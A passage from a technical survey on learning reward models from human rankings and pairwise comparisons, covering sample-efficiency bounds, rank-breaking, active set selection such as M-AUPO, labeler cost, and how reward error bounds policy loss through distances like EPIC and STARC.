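Saha and Gopalan call the result for winners surprising, since a choice among many items seems to reveal more. Recording the winner among 16 equally good responses takes four bits, against one bit for a pair, but most of those bits reflect chance. They explain that it is harder for a good item to show its quality by winning once against many rivals than by beating a single one.

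A robotics simulation in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) also fits the calculation. The algorithm learned the reward for driving a car and for landing a spacecraft by asking a simulated person 25 questions. It learned faster from full rankings than from top choices, with either three or five options. Rankings of three options worked as well as top choices among five. By the formulas above, a ranking of three is worth 2.33 comparisons and a top choice among five is worth 1.60. The formulas apply only roughly here because the algorithm chose its options deliberately.

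### Fitting the ranking whole or in pairs

A developer can fit a reward model to full rankings in two ways. The first maximizes the Plackett-Luce probability of each whole ranking (the full likelihood). The second, rank-breaking, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, splits each ranking of K alternatives into its K(K−1)/2 pairs and fits them as if they were independent comparisons. Rank-breaking still converges to the true reward if people follow the Plackett-Luce model, because each pair taken alone then follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

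Zhu and colleagues prove a bound for each method. For the full likelihood, their Theorem 4.1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma_D+\lambda I} \le C\sqrt{\frac{K^4\,(d+\log(1/\delta))}{\kappa^2 n}+\lambda B^2}, \qquad \kappa=\exp(-4LB).$$

For rank-breaking, Theorem 4.2 gives the same expression without K⁴ and with the larger κ from the pairwise proof. Taken literally, the bound with K⁴ would require about 410 times as many rankings of nine as pairwise comparisons for the same accuracy, and the rank-breaking bound would require the same number of each. A ranking of nine would then be at best no more informative than a pairwise comparison, and the full likelihood would be a worse way to fit rankings than rank-breaking.

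Theorem 4.3 points the other way. As n grows, both estimates approach normal distributions centered on θ*, and the full likelihood has the smaller variance. This is a general property of maximum likelihood. Rank-breaking multiplies pair probabilities together, and their product is not the probability of the ranking, so it uses the data less efficiently. (Theorem 4.3 as printed doubles the information in a ranking by counting each pair in both orders. The appendix has the missing factor of ½.)

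Zhu and colleagues say that the K⁴ probably comes from loose analysis, and a comparison with the equal-reward calculation shows where it arises. The data covariance averages over the pairs within each question, so for randomly drawn responses it is about 2S at every K. Extra alternatives therefore don't change how error is measured in the bound, so any benefit from them must appear on the right-hand side, which comes from dividing noise by curvature, as in the pairwise proof.

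| | Squared noise | Curvature | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full likelihood, as the proof bounds it | K⁴ | constant | K⁴ |
| Full likelihood, equal rewards | K | K | 1/K |
| Rank-breaking, as the proof bounds it | K⁴ | K² | constant |
| Rank-breaking, equal rewards | K³ | K² | 1/K |

The table shows only how each quantity grows with K. For the full likelihood, the proof allows the errors in a ranking to reinforce each other as much as they possibly could, and it credits the ranking with no more curvature than a single top choice would have. The proof for rank-breaking also overstates the noise, but it counts the curvature of every pair, and the two powers of K cancel. Neither theorem captures the real improvement, which is a squared error that shrinks like 1/K. (Both printed proofs also replace a matrix of rank d with a multiple of the identity, after which the noise bound no longer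 follows. Keeping the rank repairs this and leaves the stated results intact.)

With equal rewards, the efficiency of rank-breaking has an exact formula too. In the gradient of the rank-broken loss, the response in place r has weight (K+1)/2 − r. The variance of a random place from 1 to K is (K²−1)/12, and working through the algebra gives a worth of

$$\frac{3K(K-1)}{2(K+1)}$$

pairwise comparisons per ranking. This is 3.6 for a ranking of four, against 3.83 with the full likelihood, and 10.8 for a ranking of nine, against 12.34. Rank-breaking therefore wastes 6% of the information at K = 4 and 12% at K = 9. The loss approaches 25% as K grows.

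Zhu and colleagues compared the methods in a simulation with K = 4 and K = 9, drawing three-dimensional features and the true parameter from Gaussian distributions and varying n from 10 to 500. Both methods' errors shrank as n grew, and the full likelihood had the smaller error. Its advantage was larger at K = 9, as the theory predicts.

This advantage depends on people being as careful at the bottom of a ranking as at the top. Under equal rewards, the full likelihood gives neighboring places r and r + 1 weights that differ by 1/(K − r). In a ranking of nine, the difference is 1/8 between first and second place and 1 between eighth and ninth. If a tired labeler swaps the last two responses, the gradient changes eight times as much as if they had swapped the first two. Rank-breaking treats both swaps alike, so it may be the better choice despite its small loss of efficiency.

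Rank-breaking makes it easy to overstate confidence. Software that treats the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine as independent will report standard errors that are too small by a factor of about 1.8 (√(10/3)). This matters for methods that choose a policy by its worst plausible value, because they depend on an accurate estimate of uncertainty.

### Choosing the set before any answers arrive

So far the responses in each question were random draws. A developer with many candidate responses can instead choose sets whose rankings will be most informative. In *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (2024), Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues do this with a D-optimal design, a classical tool for planning experiments. They look for a probability distribution π over all K-item subsets of N items that maximizes

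$$\log\det\left(\sum_{S}\pi(S)\sum_{\{j,k\}\subseteq S}(\phi_j-\phi_k)(\phi_j-\phi_k)^\top\right).$$

The matrix in brackets is the expected data covariance, up to a constant factor. The larger its determinant, the smaller the volume of parameters that remain plausible after people answer. The formula contains no rewards, so a developer can compute the whole design before asking any questions.

The difficulty is the number of subsets, since there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten answers from 100. At each step, the standard Frank-Wolfe algorithm improves the design by shifting some probability to the subset that would raise the objective fastest, but finding this subset requires checking all of them. Thekumparampil and colleagues' version, DopeWolfe, checks only a random sample at each step (up to 100,000 subsets in their largest experiments). They prove that it still converges to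 the optimal design.

Like Theorem 4.1, the error bound of Thekumparampil and colleagues gets worse as K grows. The squared errors in reward differences, summed over all pairs of items, are at most of order N²K⁴d²/n, up to logarithmic factors. In their experiments, however, the fitted reward put fewer pairs of answers in the wrong order when K was 3 than when it was 2. They generated Plackett-Luce rankings of two or three answers from a randomly chosen linear reward with 100 features, using 30,000 questions from Nectar, a public dataset with seven answers per question. They also used single questions with 100 answers each from two search datasets. DopeWolfe beat random selection, and they describe the saving in sample size on Nectar as an order of magnitude.

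This saving is measured by ranking accuracy, which counts every misordered pair equally. A policy only needs the best answer to each prompt, so the number of questions saved in training one could be quite different.

A further experiment used the relevance rankings supplied with the two search datasets instead of simulated answers. Larger K again gave better results, and DopeWolfe again beat random selection. But each list's ranking was fixed, so the answers had no noise and could not become less reliable as K grew.

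### Choosing the set as answers arrive

*Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (Lee, Yi and Oh, 2025) gives the first policy guarantee for rankings that improves as the ranked sets get larger. In each round t, its online algorithm, M-AUPO (Maximizing Average Uncertainty for Preference Optimization), receives a prompt $s_t$ from an unknown distribution and picks a set $S_t$ of between 2 and K responses from N candidates. A person ranks the chosen responses, and the algorithm updates its estimate $\hat\theta_t$. After n rounds, it outputs the greedy policy for its final estimate.

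To choose a set, M-AUPO keeps a matrix $H_t$, the curvature accumulated in earlier rounds plus a multiple of the identity. For a feature difference x, the quantity $\|x\|_{H_t^{-1}}$ is large if past answers leave the corresponding reward difference uncertain. With rank-breaking, the score of a set S is

$$f_t(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{\{a,a'\}\subseteq S} g'(\hat\theta_t^\top x_{aa'})\,\|x_{aa'}\|^2_{H_t^{-1}}, \qquad x_{aa'}=\phi(s_t,a)-\phi(s_t,a').$$

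Each pair contributes its uncertainty multiplied by g′, which is small when the predicted winner is almost certain. Finding the best set would generally be too slow, so the algorithm builds a set greedily. It starts with the highest-scoring pair and repeatedly adds the response that raises the score most. It stops when the set has K members or when every addition would lower the score.

Dividing by |S| rarely favors small sets. If all the values of g′ are equal, the score is proportional to the total squared distance of the responses from their mean. Adding a response never reduces this total, so the set always grows to K. The algorithm stops early only if the remaining candidates have predicted rewards so far from the others that comparisons with them would provide little information.

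A second version uses the full likelihood. It scores a set by the expected spread of features at each stage of the ranking, which requires averaging over possible rankings. The rank-breaking version avoids this average and takes less computation. Both versions update the estimate with a few gradient-like steps per round instead of refitting to all past data, so the computation per round does not grow over time.

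### The guarantee for M-AUPO

For the rank-breaking version, Lee and colleagues prove that, with high probability and provided K² is at most a constant times Bd,

$$\text{SubOpt}(\hat\pi) \le \tilde O\left(\frac{d}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{1}{|S_t|}}+\frac{d^2e^{6B}}{n}\right).$$

The features have norm at most 1 here, and Õ omits logarithmic factors and powers of B. If every set has K members, the first term is d/√(Kn), so it halves when the sets grow from two members to eight. The full-likelihood version has the same first term, but its second term is K⁴ times larger.

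The main argument has four steps:

1. On prompt $s_t$, the final policy's loss is at most the parameter error, which is about √d, multiplied by $u_t$, the uncertainty about the difference between the best response and the policy's own choice.
2. Those two responses were available as a pair in round t. The algorithm starts from the best-scoring pair and never accepts a lower score, so the score of $S_t$ is at least a constant times $u_t^2$.
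3. The information gained in round t is about $|S_t|$ times the score. Measured relative to what the algorithm already knows, the total gain over all rounds is at most about d, because uncertainty about each of the d directions can shrink only so far.
4. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the sum of the $u_t$ is at most $\sqrt{\sum_t 1/|S_t|}$ times $\sqrt{\sum_t |S_t|u_t^2}$. The latter factor is at most about √d. Multiplying by the √d from the first step and dividing by n gives the first term of the bound.

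The second step needs g′ to be reasonably large for the pair in question, and a worst-case bound would bring back the exponential dependence on the range of rewards. Lee and colleagues avoid this by setting aside "warm-up" rounds, in which some pair of responses is still very uncertain. In every other round, the best response and the policy's choice differ by at most one unit of reward, so g′ cannot be tiny. The split is used only in the proof, so the algorithm doesn't need to identify the warm-up rounds. The same method removes the exponential dependence from the leading term of many existing pairwise analyses.

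The exponential still appears in the bound on the number of warm-up rounds, which produces the second term. That term shrinks like 1/n, faster than the first term's 1/√n, but it is so large at first that it falls below the first term only when n exceeds about $d^2Ke^{12B}$. With 100 features, sets of four and B = 1, this is 6.5 billion rankings, ignoring constants and logarithms. The theorem shows that larger sets help once there are enough rankings, but it gives little information about datasets of realistic size.

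The proof has another term, of order 1/√n, for the difference between the observed prompts and the distribution they came from. This term does not shrink as K grows. Lee and colleagues bound it with a martingale inequality, which requires each prompt's deviation to average zero given the past. This condition fails because the final policy depends on all the prompts. A standard argument that covers all greedy policies at once should repair the proof, with a term of about √(d/n), which is still smaller than the leading term as long as K is well below d.

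Lee and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a suboptimality below a constant times d/(K√n). They say this matches the upper bound when every set has K members, but the upper bound is d/√(Kn), which is larger by a factor of √K, or three for sets of nine.

The information calculation suggests that the lower bound is the loose one. If features have norm at most 1, their variance summed over all directions is at most 1, so each stage of a ranking adds at most one unit of information. A ranking of K alternatives has K − 1 stages, so n rankings provide less than Kn units, or Kn/d per direction if the information is spread evenly. The error in each of the d coordinates is then at least about √(d/(Kn)), and the whole error vector has length at least about d/√(Kn). Reaching a lower bound of d/(K√n) would require information to grow like K², as if all the pairs in a ranking were independent.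 This argument is heuristic, not a proof, but it agrees with Saha and Gopalan's finding that observing the top m places is about as informative as observing m winners.

### M-AUPO in experiments

Lee and colleagues first tested M-AUPO on artificial data with five features, 100 prompts and 100 candidate responses. Suboptimality fell steadily as K rose from 2 to 10. After 200 rounds with K = 5, it was 0.02 with rank-breaking and 0.04 with full-likelihood fitting. Choosing five responses at random gave 0.07 and 0.08 with the same two fitting methods. Pairing the response that currently looked best with a random one gave 0.13 and 0.14.

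Rank-breaking did better here even though the full likelihood is more efficient in theory. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the selection rule, because the full-likelihood version can only approximate its average over rankings.

They then used 5,000 prompts each from Nectar and TREC-DL, a search dataset with 100 answers to each question. The features were the 2,048 numbers in the last hidden layer of a small language model, and they treated another model's reward scores as the true reward. This is a harder test because one model's scores may not be linear in another's features. Suboptimality again fell as K rose from 2 to 7. With K = 3, M-AUPO's suboptimality after 20,000 rounds was 0.22 on TREC-DL and 0.17 on Nectar (on a rescaled measure), compared with 0.29 and 0.21 for random sets.

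Careful selection therefore helped moderately on real text, and least on Nectar, which has only seven answers to choose from. DopeWolfe did worse than random sets in all these comparisons, but Lee and colleagues ran it on each prompt separately, so it could not use information from one prompt when choosing answers for another. Thekumparampil and colleagues describe a version that combines many prompts in one design, which might have done better.

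### What a larger K costs the labeler

All these guarantees are stated in numbers of questions, but a person takes much longer to rank nine responses than to choose between two. The table below applies the large-sample formula to a reward with 100 features, assuming that the responses have nearly equal rewards and that the target root-mean-square error on compared pairs is 0.5. The last column gives the smallest average number of two-way judgements that could suffice to sort the responses or find the best one.

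| Format | Questions | Responses to read | Two-way judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | 1,600 | 3,200 | 1,600 |
| Best of 4 | 1,070 | 4,270 | 3,200 |
| Ranking of 4 | 420 | 1,670 | 1,910 |
| Best of 9 | 900 | 8,100 | 7,200 |
| Ranking of 9 | 130 | 1,170 | 2,390 |

Rankings reduce the time labelers spend reading, but not the time they spend judging. If the responses are long and most of a labeler's time goes into reading them, a ranking of four nearly halves the work. If the responses are short and the hard part is deciding between them, pairs take the least work. Picking the best of more than two responses is less efficient than comparing a pair in both reading and judging, so it makes sense mainly where people already make that choice, as when they select one of several pictures they requested.

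These figures assume that people are equally reliable at every K. Thekumparampil and colleagues keep K small because people cannot give high-quality feedback on many choices at once, and Zhu and colleagues treat K as a small constant because human memory is limited. InstructGPT's longest rankings exceeded the recommended maximum of seven.

Noisier choices act like a higher temperature in the choice model. When rewards are nearly equal, the information in an answer is inversely proportional to the square of the temperature. If most of the effort is reading, a ranking of four therefore beats pairs until its temperature is about 38% higher. A ranking of nine beats a ranking of four only if its temperature is less than about 20% higher. Most of the possible saving is reached by K = 4, and moderate fatigue could cancel the rest.

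A possible compromise is to ask for only part of the ranking. The first three places among nine responses are worth 5.2 comparisons, 42% of what the full ranking is worth, and the labeler doesn't have to sort weak answers that a good policy would never give. This works only if the nine responses differ, since near-copies add reading but little information, and the choice model's assumptions fit them less well.

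The experiments with M-AUPO and DopeWolfe did not measure how human error grows with K, because their answers came from simulations or fixed rankings. A developer could measure this by showing people the same responses in pairs and in larger sets, then fitting a separate reward to each kind of answer. If the reward differences fitted to the larger sets are 20% smaller, the temperature for those sets is 25% higher. An increase of that size would be enough to eliminate the advantage of nine responses over four, if the rankings of four were as reliable as the pairs.

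## When does a small reward error guarantee a small loss in policy value?

If every response's fitted reward is within ε of its true reward, the greedy policy's true reward is at most 2ε below the optimum. This is the simplest Lipschitz bound, which limits suboptimality to a fixed constant times some measure of reward error. It holds regardless of how people choose or what form the reward takes, but it requires the error to be small on every response, including those nobody compared.

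### The 2ε bound

Write Ĵ(π) for the value of a policy under the fitted reward. Adding and subtracting two terms splits the suboptimality into three parts:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi) = \big[J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\hat J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\big].$$

Each outer bracket is the difference between the true and fitted values of a single policy. These values are averages of rewards that differ by at most ε, so each outer bracket is at most ε. The middle bracket cannot be positive, because $\hat\pi$ has the highest fitted value of any policy. The total is therefore at most 2ε.

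If training is imperfect and stops at a policy whose fitted value is ω below the maximum, the middle bracket can be as large as ω, and the bound becomes 2ε + ω. If training can reach only some policies, the same argument holds with π* defined as the best policy it can reach.

An example with two responses shows that the factor of 2 cannot be improved. Suppose A has true reward 0.2 and B has true reward 0, but both have fitted reward 0.1, so each fitted reward is off by 0.1. The two responses tie under the fitted reward, and if the policy picks B, it loses 0.2. This worst case occurs only when the fitted reward underrates the better response and overrates the worse one.

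### Only errors within a prompt matter

The largest error is the wrong measure for choice data, because choices don't reveal whether the same constant has been added to every reward for a prompt. If the true rewards are 2, 1 and 0, fitted rewards of 102, 101 and 100 are as good as a perfect fit. But the largest error, ε, is 100, so the bound guarantees only that the loss is at most 200.

Let $e(s,a)$ be the fitted reward minus the true reward, $a^*$ the best response to prompt s and $\hat a$ the response that the greedy policy picks. The loss at this prompt is

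$$r(s,a^*)-r(s,\hat a) = e(s,\hat a)-e(s,a^*)-\big[\hat r(s,\hat a)-\hat r(s,a^*)\big] \le \max_a e(s,a)-\min_a e(s,a).$$

The bracket is never negative because $\hat a$ has the highest fitted reward. The right side is the spread of the error at the prompt, and the suboptimality is at most the average of this spread over prompts. Adding a constant to every fitted reward for a prompt doesn't change the spread. The spread equals twice the largest absolute error that remains after adding the constant that makes that error smallest, so this is the 2ε bound with the arbitrary constants removed.

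The spread is the "worst error on any pair" from the earlier example with four responses. A small spread guarantees a small loss, but the loss can also be small when the spread is large. In that example, one fit had a spread of 1.1 and lost 1, nearly the maximum for that spread, while another had a spread of 3 and lost nothing.

The derivation also shows that only two errors matter at each prompt, the error on the best response and the error on the response the policy picks. The guarantee has to cover every response because nobody knows in advance which two these will be, and the policy tends to pick a response whose reward the fitted model overestimates.

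### What changes smoothly and what jumps

The Lipschitz bound applies to the best achievable value, which is the average over prompts of the highest available reward. If no reward changes by more than ε, the highest reward for each prompt changes by at most ε, so the best achievable value is a Lipschitz function of the reward with constant 1. The policy can still change a lot when the reward model changes slightly.

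A tiny change in the reward model can change which response the greedy policy picks. Suppose response A is truly one unit better than response B. A reward model that scores A higher by 0.001 leads to no loss, while one that scores B higher by 0.001 leads to a loss of 1. This is consistent with the bound, because both models misjudge the difference between A and B by about one unit. The bound limits the loss based on how far a reward model is from the truth, but it doesn't guarantee that two similar, inaccurate models lead to similar losses.

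Because the greedy policy changes in jumps, many reward errors cause no loss. Let the gap at a prompt be the true reward of the best response minus that of the second-best. The greedy policy loses nothing if it picks the best response and at least the gap otherwise. Its loss is also at most the spread of the error, so if the gap exceeds the spread, the loss must be zero.

This margin argument can improve the bound a great deal. Suppose the spread is 0.2 at every prompt, and the gaps are uniformly distributed between 0 and 2. The policy can then go wrong on at most 10% of prompts, and it loses at most 0.2 on each, so the average loss is at most 0.02 instead of 0.2. Halving the spread would halve both numbers and reduce the bound to 0.005. With gaps like these, the loss shrinks with the square of the reward error. (A KL penalty leads to a quadratic bound for a different reason.)

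A language model can nearly always produce a trivial rewording of its best answer, so the gap between its best and second-best responses is close to zero. The argument can instead use the gap between a group of near-best responses and the rest. If several responses are within 0.01 of the best and all others are at least 0.5 worse, any spread below 0.5 guarantees a loss of at most 0.01. A developer would still need to know how often prompts have such a gap, which depends on the true reward.

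### From parameter error to a number of choices

The estimation bounds in the earlier sections control the data-weighted parameter error, which averages over the pairs that people compared, but they do not directly control the spread. For a linear reward, a short calculation links the parameter error to policy value.

Let ψ(π) be the average feature vector of a policy's responses, so that J(π) = θ*ᵀψ(π). The three-part split then gives

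$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi) \le (\theta^*-\hat\theta)^\top\big(\psi(\pi^*)-\psi(\hat\pi)\big) \le \|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma_D+\lambda I}\;\Lambda,$$

$$\Lambda = \|\psi(\pi^*)-\psi(\hat\pi)\|_{(\Sigma_D+\lambda I)^{-1}}.$$

The last inequality follows from Cauchy-Schwarz, with the covariance weighting one norm and its inverse weighting the other. Λ measures how poorly the data cover the direction in which the two policies differ, so it is small if people compared many pairs that differ in that direction.

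Lemma 3.1 of Zhu and colleagues bounds the parameter error. With their suggested value of λ, and with ε now standing for the loss that a developer is willing to accept, the number of pairwise comparisons that suffices is of order

$$n \approx \frac{(d+\log(1/\delta))\,\Lambda^2}{\kappa^2\varepsilon^2}.$$

Halving the acceptable loss therefore quadruples the number of comparisons needed, as does doubling Λ. For full rankings, the earlier information calculation suggests that n falls roughly in proportion to 1/K.

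Suppose people compared random pairs from four candidate responses to each prompt, and the policy must pick one of the same four. Each of the six possible pairs then makes up a sixth of the data. This includes whichever pair contains the best response and the policy's pick, so Λ is at most √6, or about 2.4. With 100 features, LB = 1 and an acceptable loss of 0.1, the explicit constants of Guoxi Chen and colleagues give about 8 million comparisons, while the large-sample formula gives about 570,000.

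The factor d comes from using the same data to fit the reward and to choose the policy. If the fitted reward were used only to predict the difference in value between two policies fixed in advance, the typical error would be about Λ/√(κn) in large samples, with no d. But $\hat\pi$ is chosen for having the highest fitted value, which favors policies whose values are overestimated. The errors that inflate a policy's value can lie in any of the d directions, so the bound has to cover all of them at once.

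Zhu and colleagues prove that the formula's dependence on d, Λ and ε cannot be improved in general. In their Theorem 3.10, Λ measures how well the data cover the features of the best policy alone. For more than six features, Λ of at least 2 and n at least a constant times dΛ², every method has a loss of at least a constant times Λ√(d/n) on some problem. This lower bound does not contain κ, so it does not establish whether the dependence on the reward range can be improved.

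A weakness of the formula is that Λ depends on $\hat\pi$, so Λ is unknown until training ends. If the two policies differ in a direction about which the data give no information, Λ² grows in proportion to n, and no number of comparisons satisfies the formula.

### Problems with many steps

So far each prompt has led to one response and one reward. A robot or a software agent acts many times, and each action affects the situations it meets later. If it takes H steps and the reward of every step is within ε of the truth, the value of any policy is off by at most Hε, so the loss is at most 2Hε. Many theorems instead weight the reward t steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor γ is below 1. The errors then add up to at most

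$$\varepsilon(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots)=\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

and the loss is at most 2ε/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99, this is 200ε. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove bounds of this kind for other measures of reward error too.

This factor can occur. Suppose the agent's first action commits it to one of two loops, which it then repeats forever. If the fitted reward is ε too low at every step of the better loop and ε too high at every step of the other, the agent can lose 2ε per step by choosing the worse loop.

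For language models the factor often disappears, because a standard reward model scores only the finished response, even if we treat each token as a step. Each response then has a single reward error, so the loss without discounting is at most 2ε, however long the response is. The factor returns if a reward model scores every step of a long task.

The horizon H also affects how hard the reward is to learn. When people compare whole sequences of actions, their choices depend on the difference in total reward, which can reach 2HLB. The curvature constant κ in Lemma 5.1 of Zhu and colleagues therefore shrinks exponentially with H. For ten steps with LB = 0.5, κ is 0.000045, the same as for a single step with LB = 5. Their policy bound has no separate factor of H because the features of both the compared sequences and the policies are sums over steps, which are already part of Λ. The bound assumes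 that the learner knows how actions lead to new states.

Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026), in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, drop this assumption. The reward and the dynamics (the probabilities of moving between states) must be smooth, but neither needs to be linear in a finite list of features. In each round, their algorithm runs two policies from the same starting state and learns only which of the two runs a person prefers. They prove that the average loss per round goes to zero as the number of rounds grows.

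The rate depends heavily on how smooth the functions are. For very smooth functions, the bound on the average loss after n rounds falls almost as fast as $1/\sqrt n$. If the smoothness parameter is only half the number of dimensions, the bound falls as $n^{-1/12}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving it takes 4,096 times as many rounds. With rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, the method's performance also depends on the value of 1/g′ at a gap of H. For ten steps, that value is about 22,000.

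### When the dynamics are inexact

An error in the dynamics can reduce policy value far more than an error of the same size in the reward, because a wrong next state can change everything that follows. If an agent plans with a model that puts a small share τ of the probability on the wrong next states, and per-step rewards are between 0 and 1, the error can add up to 2γτ/(1−γ)² to the loss. For γ = 0.99, where the maximum total reward is 100, a reward error of 0.001 lowers policy value by at most 0.2, whereas a τ of 0.001 can lower it by nearly 20.

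An inexact model of the environment's dynamics can also make the reward model less accurate, even before any planning. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies an agent that cannot see the true state of its environment, such as a chatbot that sees a user's words but not the user's goals. The agent keeps a "belief", a probability distribution over possible states, and updates it after every observation using a learned dynamics model. The features used to fit the reward are averages over this belief, so errors in the dynamics model distort them.

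Errors in the belief could accumulate from step to step. Zolnouri and Cayci prove that they stay bounded if the influence of the environment's past states fades quickly enough and the observations are suitably noisy. Their condition is that a number α, computed from the transition and observation probabilities, is below 1. The expected belief error is then at most 1/(1−α) times the error the learned model adds at each step, so at most ten times if α = 0.9. They acknowledge the condition can be too strict for almost deterministic environments.

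For n comparisons of sequences of T steps, they bound the data-weighted parameter error by three terms. Without the constants, these are

$$\frac{\sqrt d}{\kappa\sqrt n} \;+\; \frac{T\,\varepsilon_b}{\sqrt\zeta} \;+\; \sqrt\zeta,$$

where $\varepsilon_b$ is the average belief error and ζ is a small weight on every direction, like λ in Lemma 3.1. More comparisons shrink only the leading term. The others come from the distorted features and from the weight ζ, which must be large enough to keep the distorted covariance usable. With the value of ζ in their theorem, both are of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon_b}$.

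The bound therefore has a floor that more human comparisons cannot lower. Cutting the belief error to a quarter halves the floor, and on the order of $1/\varepsilon_b$ comparisons are enough to bring the statistical error down to the same level. Beyond that point, a developer would gain more from a better model of the environment than from more comparisons. Zolnouri and Cayci bound only the reward error and leave policy training to future work, so their theorem does not yet bound the lost value.

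### EPIC, a distance that ignores harmless differences

In a sequential problem, adding a constant to every reward in one state is no longer harmless, because the agent's actions affect whether it reaches that state. Some other changes are harmless. Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that one can choose any function Φ of the state and replace the reward R(s, a, s′) for moving from s to s′ with

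$$R(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

without changing which policies are best. Over a whole run, the added terms cancel except for −Φ at the starting state, which no policy can influence. This change is called potential shaping. With γ = 0 it reduces to subtracting a constant for each prompt, so it generalizes the freedom that choices leave open. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is harmless too.

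A useful distance between rewards should ignore both changes. Ordinary distances do not, so the distance between a reward and its double can be large even though they rank all policies identically. A reward whose values are all tiny is also close to its negative, which ranks all policies in the opposite order.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, propose the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. To remove shaping, it replaces each reward with

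$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where S, A and S′ are independent random draws of a state, an action and a next state. If shaping lowers every reward in state s by Φ(s), the average R(s, A, S′) falls by the same amount, and subtracting it cancels the change. For single-step problems, the formula simply subtracts the average reward of the responses to each prompt.

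EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two transformed rewards over a "coverage distribution" of transitions that the user chooses. The distance, $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and scale, and 1 for exact opposites. The distances below are for the earlier example, with true rewards of 2, 1, 0 and −1 and all four responses equally likely under the coverage distribution.

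| Fitted rewards for A, B, C, D | EPIC distance | Lost value |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 0, −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.4, 1.5, 0, −1 | 0.18 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 0, 3 | 0.77 | 3 |

Unlike the parameter error, EPIC ranks the three fits correctly, but only if the coverage distribution includes D. If the distribution contained only A, B and C, the EPIC distance in the last row would be zero even though the policy loses 3.

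The regret bound of Gleave and colleagues makes this dependence explicit. Let M be a number such that no transition is ever more than M times as likely under either reward's optimal policy as under the coverage distribution. Then the loss under reward $R_A$ from following the optimal policy for $R_B$ is at most

$$\frac{16\,M\,\|R_A\|_2}{1-\gamma}\;D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B).$$

Leaving out D would make M infinite. A uniform coverage distribution always makes M finite, but M can still be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions, which is 4,096 for a toy problem with 32 states and four actions.

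The constant 16 is also large. By the definition of M, the value of any policy the theorem covers is at most M‖R_A‖₂/(1−γ) in absolute value, so the loss is at most twice that. The theorem improves on this trivial bound only when the EPIC distance is below 1/8, which requires a correlation above 0.97. Even the middle row of the table falls outside this range.

EPIC deliberately ignores the environment's dynamics. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers A to B to C, and a learned reward that prefers A to C to B. A policy trained on the learned reward goes to A and passes every test until a change in the environment puts A out of reach. It then goes to C, the worst option. Measuring the distance between the two rewards can reveal the problem before this happens. Testing the trained policy also doesn't show whether a failure comes from a bad reward or bad training.

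However, a distance that ignores the environment's dynamics cannot guarantee that a large distance means a large loss. If the environment moves to a random state whatever the agent does, every policy is equally good, so the loss is zero for any pair of rewards, however different they are.

### DARD and rewards for impossible events

EPIC's averages pair up states at random, so they include transitions that can never happen. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) point out in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that a learned reward is unreliable on these transitions. For example, the training data for a home robot's reward model contains no cases of the robot teleporting across a room, so the reward the model gives that event is arbitrary.

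Wulfe and colleagues' Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) draws next states from a model of the environment. In simulations of multi-agent navigation and of a robot arm, it predicted the performance of trained policies better than EPIC did. But they do not prove a regret bound for DARD, and one of its averages can still include impossible transitions. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) introduces a distance for sparse data that has a regret bound, similar to EPIC's, for optimal policies.

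### STARC and bounds in both directions

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) starts from a complete list of the changes to a reward that preserve its ranking of all policies in a given environment. The changes are potential shaping, positive scaling, S′-redistribution and any combination of these. S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's expected reward. For example, a certain reward of 1 is equivalent to a reward of 2 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails.

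A STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) metric removes all three in steps:

1. Canonicalisation replaces each reward R with a standard representative c(R), which is the same for all rewards that differ only by shaping and redistribution. The function c must be linear.
2. Normalisation divides c(R) by its size, which removes the scale. One possible measure of size is the difference between the highest and lowest value that any policy can achieve. If c(R) is zero, it stays zero.
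3. The distance between the two normalised rewards is then measured with any norm, or with any metric that stays within constant factors of one.

A convenient canonicalisation uses a fixed policy π, such as one that acts at random. Let $V^\pi(s)$ be the expected total reward from state s onwards under π. Then

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S')-V^\pi(s)+\gamma V^\pi(S')\big],$$

where S′ follows the environment's dynamics. This is how much better it is to take action a once and then follow π than to follow π from the start. It only requires samples from the environment and an estimate of $V^\pi$, both of which are routine in reinforcement learning.

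Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC metric d gives an upper bound on the loss. There is a constant U such that whenever reward $R_2$ rates policy $\pi_2$ at least as highly as $\pi_1$,

$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2) \le U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi)-\min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\,d(R_1,R_2).$$

The inequality covers any two policies, whereas Gleave and colleagues stated theirs for optimal ones, so it also applies to training that stops early. If $R_2$ is the fitted reward and training improves the policy as measured by $R_2$, the policy's true value can fall by at most the right-hand side. This loss is expressed as a share of the range of values that policies can achieve.

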